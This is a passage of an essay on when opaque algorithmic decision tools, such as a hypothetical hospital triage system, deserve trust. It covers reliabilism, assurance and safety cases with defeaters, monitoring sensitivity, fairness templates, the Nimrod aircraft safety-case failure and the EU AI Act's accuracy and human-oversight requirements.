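- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and validation compares its results with the world.
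- Robustness analysis, which here means finding out whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- The past successes and failures of the techniques used to build the program.
- Expert knowledge.

They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, but accept that climate scientists must rely on experts because validation data are scarce. They do not measure how much reliability each source provides, and they admit they can't say where the chain of reasons for trusting each method ends.

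Agreement between models is weaker evidence than Durán and Formanek suggest. Their main example is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented whole populations connected by travel. The two agreed closely about when the epidemic would peak, and Durán and Formanek take this as good reason to believe the result. But both simulations used the same starting conditions, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions. Similarly, retrained versions of the American health score would probably have shared its mistake about need.

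It is also unclear which process has to be reliable. The triage tool described earlier makes serious errors only for cancer patients. When it ranks a woman with cancer, the process could be "ranking a patient", with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, or "ranking a cancer patient", with a rate of 1 in 100. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed solution. In practice, a hospital should report error rates for the narrowest groups on which it has enough data, and should not quote the overall rate to a patient whose group has a higher one.

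### When a good record is not enough

Suppose a triage tool ranks 99 patients in 100 correctly but puts a man with a burst appendix at the back of the queue. When he asks why he had to wait, the hospital can reply that the tool is usually right. That explains why the hospital believed the ranking, but not which facts about him the tool used, so he can't find out whether it mistakenly used another patient's temperature.

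A lower error rate is a good reason to buy an opaque tool instead of a transparent one. If the opaque tool missed 1 emergency in 1,000 and the transparent one missed 3, many patients would prefer the opaque one. Defenders of opaque tools could add that people use thermometers without demanding reasons for the readings, and that doctors' explanations often have little to do with how they decided. But the hospital still owes something to a patient it fails, and a low average error rate can't help him correct a mistake in his own case.

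In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) treat part of this complaint as a matter of autonomy. They think, for example, that a hiring or credit system may constrain people's autonomy if it assesses them on features they would not reasonably endorse and cannot control. On this view, people have an interest in which features a system uses as well as how often it is right.

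A hospital can meet much of a patient's demand for reasons without explaining every step of the computation. It can show him which readings the tool used and tell him that a temperature one degree higher would have moved him to the front of the queue. A search for changes in the readings that would flip the tool's decision produces this information. If he says he took paracetamol an hour ago, which lowers a fever, the nurse has a reason to examine him again.

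### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. When the argument concerns only safety, engineers call it a safety case. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Regulators in defence, aviation and health care often ask for them before approving a system.

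The writer of a case for trust starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A defeater is a fact that would undermine one of these steps. Suppose a hospital claims that its tool misses fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000, citing a summer audit that found no missed emergencies. If a later audit finds 50 missed emergencies among 10,000 patients, the claim is probably false. If the summer auditors only reread the tool's own notes, their evidence is worthless. If winter brings different illnesses, the summer audit may be sound but doesn't support a claim about the whole year.

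Developers of the most advanced AI models have also taken up safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. The institute's researchers have worked on several kinds of argument, including one that a model is unable to carry out a dangerous cyberattack. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims about what a system can do from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. The developer of a triage tool can't argue that it is unable to cause harm, because its job of deciding who waits gives it the power to harm people. The safety case has to rest mainly on constraints, such as who uses the tool and which decisions it must leave to a nurse.

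### A case for an invented triage tool

Suppose a tool estimates the risk that an adult arriving at a hospital's emergency department will become critically ill within six hours. Patients with an estimated risk above 10 per cent see a doctor at once and the rest wait, unless the tool defers the decision to a senior nurse. The main claim in the case for trust is that the tool is acceptable for this use in this department whenever a senior nurse is on duty. Six smaller claims support it.

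| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has listed the uncertain quantities | Doctors, nurses and former patients review the list separately and find nothing to add | A serious error comes from something missing from the list, such as a patient's usual blood pressure |
| Their ranges come from data | Staff measure 500 patients again with a second, calibrated device | The developer narrowed a range because it produced too many flips |
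| The tool finds flips and defers those cases | Testers vary all the quantities together for 1,000 past patients, and every case that flips goes to the nurse | Some decisions flip only when two readings change together, and the tool varies one at a time |
| Harm in use is bounded | Reviewers follow up 2,995 patients whom the tool told to wait and find no missed emergency | Some patients went home untreated, and the reviewers left them out |
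| Affected people can contest decisions | Of 100 waiting patients, 90 know how to ask for a new assessment, and nurses sometimes change the ranking | Patients who speak little English hardly ever ask |
| Monitoring will withdraw the tool when an assumption fails | In a drill, staff feed in faulty readings, and the tool is out of use within an hour | An alarm sounded last winter, and nobody on duty had the authority to act |

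The last column is the most useful part of the table because each entry gives a reviewer something specific to look for. The figure of 2,995 patients comes from the earlier calculation for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and depends on the same assumptions.

The claim about ranges is hardest to support for moral weights, such as the one behind the 10 per cent threshold. Surveys can't show which weight is right, so the hospital can claim only that its range covers the positions people seriously defend.

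A case also accumulates doubt as it grows. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the six claims, and the main claim needs them all. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all six are true is

$$0.95^6 = 0.74$$

If nothing is assumed about how the doubts are related, the probability that the whole case holds is between 0.70 and 0.95. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole case on the least favourable assumption, she would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of each claim. Nobody can put a precise probability on a claim like "affected people can contest decisions", so these figures are more useful as a warning about how small doubts add up than as a measurement.

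Monitoring is often less sensitive than it sounds. Suppose that each month reviewers check 500 of the patients the tool told to wait, and the hospital withdraws the tool if they find three or more missed emergencies. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, which the hospital considers acceptable, a false alarm occurs in about 1.4 per cent of months. If the rate rises tenfold, the reviewers have an 88 per cent chance of raising the alarm in the first month. But if it only doubles, the chance is 8 per cent a month, and the alarm takes about a year to come on average. If the tool tells 5,000 patients a month to wait, it will by then have missed about 60 more emergencies than it would have at the acceptable rate. A hospital that wants to catch a doubling sooner has to check more patients or accept more false alarms.

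Counting missed emergencies also can't show that people have changed their minds about who should come first. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that designers can't fix ethical preferences in advance because these differ between people and change over time. They propose that designers specify how a system should gather and revise preferences while running, always within limits set by law and safety rules. Their example is a drone that balances the quality of its environmental data against privacy and disturbance to wildlife.

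The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy would make a triage tool harder to assure. If the tool changed its moral weights during use, the hospital would have tested weights that the tool no longer applied. It seems safer to give the weights an expiry date, after which the hospital must consult people again and repeat the tests.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The triage case doesn't address whether the tool is fair. Porter and colleagues make fairness central to their ethics assurance argument, a reusable template for assurance cases. Its main claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, which they define as no affected group being able to reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. A company couldn't reasonably reject a fairer system merely because it would earn less from it.

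Three supporting arguments examine benefits, unjustified harm and constraints on autonomy. Each produces a table, or matrix, showing how the system affects each group. Transparency supports all three by providing the information they need. An argument about justice then brings the tables together and rules out certain combinations:

1. No group may bear risk without any benefit.
2. No group that bears risk for a minimal benefit may go uncompensated.
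3. No group that bears risk may have its autonomy unduly constrained.

Porter and colleagues adopt the working assumption that nobody should deploy the system if the designers can't remove such a combination. The designers must also check that it doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, experts and affected people go back and forth between their principles, their judgements about the case and practical facts until everyone can endorse the distribution.

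These rules can reject a tool that improves the average. Suppose a triage tool shortens the wait by 10 minutes for 900 patients and lengthens it by 20 minutes for 100 patients with unusual symptoms. The average wait falls by

$$\frac{900 \times 10 - 100 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 7 \text{ minutes}$$

But the 100 patients bear a risk and get nothing in return. The hospital would have to change something to satisfy the first rule, perhaps by having a nurse see everyone with unusual symptoms straight away.

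The result depends on how the hospital divides people into groups. A single row for "patients" would show a benefit of 7 minutes and hide the problem. Porter and colleagues want affected people to take part in filling in the template, which should help, but patients with rare illnesses are easy to overlook. The hospital should therefore check its own results for groups that do badly, as well as asking who wants to be consulted.

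Accepting the system as a whole doesn't settle individual complaints either. The man with the burst appendix might agree that the hospital was right to introduce the tool and still want to know why it sent him to the back of the queue.

Porter and colleagues treat the remaining doubt as part of the argument. They say an assurance case gives defeasible reasons, which new facts could overturn, and they ask for evidence of benefits and hazards throughout the system's life. They leave open how to measure psychological harm or loss of privacy, and how much of either is tolerable. They illustrate the template with an imaginary robotic taxi service and leave tests on real systems to later work.

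*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places safety within a wider argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced argument covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated argument connects the technical evidence with the social and ethical claims that depend on it. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, including the principle that greater risk calls for more assurance.

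For the triage tool, an integrated case would link a test result, such as a lower detection rate in patients with unusual symptoms, to the harm it could cause and the people who would suffer it. This link matters because the engineers who know about the detection rate may never meet the committee that judges fairness. Porter and colleagues offer detailed rules about who may bear risk, but the BIG argument is more useful for tracing doubt about a component up to the decision to use the whole system. Neither provides a formula for how much doubt is acceptable.

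### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that came from the aircraft's design and later modifications.

According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that proper care would have prevented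 the loss. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Anyone who justifies relying on a system by its good record should be cautious, because the record can hide a serious fault. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave said that Nimrod aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without raising alarm. A count of crashes would have treated those flights as successes, even though the leaks were evidence of the fault that later killed a crew. A hospital should therefore investigate near misses, such as when a passing doctor happens to notice an urgent patient at the back of the queue.

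Critics of safety cases say that a writer who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 post on a system safety mailing list, also describes readers accepting an argument because it is hundreds of pages long and honest people worked hard on it. The post distinguishes this from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

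Deference to length and confirmation bias need different remedies. Shorter documents would help readers who defer to length. Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they protect will read one, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*. But a short document can be just as one-sided as a long one. To counter confirmation bias, someone has to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case's argument, and preferably someone who gains nothing from approval.

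Haddon-Cave recommended that the military rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them succinct, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. He wanted organisations to produce them in-house, because outsourcing had let the ministry stop thinking about the aircraft. He also called for independent regulation and a "questioning culture", in which people constantly ask "What if?" and "Can you prove it?".

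These are sensible proposals, but the argument for them comes mainly from studying disasters, which can't show how many accidents the remedies would prevent. Controlled evidence seems scarce. A hospital could run a small test by planting ten flaws in a copy of its triage case and giving it to two groups of reviewers. One group would judge whether the evidence supports each claim, and the other would try to find a defeater for each claim. If the second group found many more flaws, that would be good evidence for the method, at least for the kinds of flaws the hospital thought to plant.

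### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some of the evidence that belongs in a case for trust. The EU AI Act classes many systems that make ethically sensitive decisions as high-risk, including systems for triaging emergency patients. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use and make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs influence its later results.

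Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A rule that forbids staff to correct wrong results, like the one reported for Australia's home-care assessments, would be hard to reconcile with this article.

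These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Corrêa and Mönig put the maximum fine for most violations at the higher of 15 million euros and 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies.

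Complying with Article 15 would leave much of the triage case unproved. The article sets no error rate, so somebody still has to decide what level is appropriate for a tool that can leave a sick person waiting. A provider could also report its accuracy correctly but measure the wrong thing, as with the American health score, which predicted patients' costs well but was a poor guide to their need for care. The article also doesn't specifically require providers to find out how many decisions would change if the moral weights were different.

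Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but that ability doesn't show that they will do so when they should, as the American health programme illustrates. A hospital can test this by giving its nurses simulated patients whom the tool has ranked wrongly and counting how many rankings they change.

For most of the uses the Act lists, providers may assess their own compliance. A provider already convinced that its tool is safe can then repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod, completing all the paperwork without looking for evidence that the tool is unsafe. Before buying such a tool, a hospital should ask which defeaters the provider looked for, who carried out the search and what they found.
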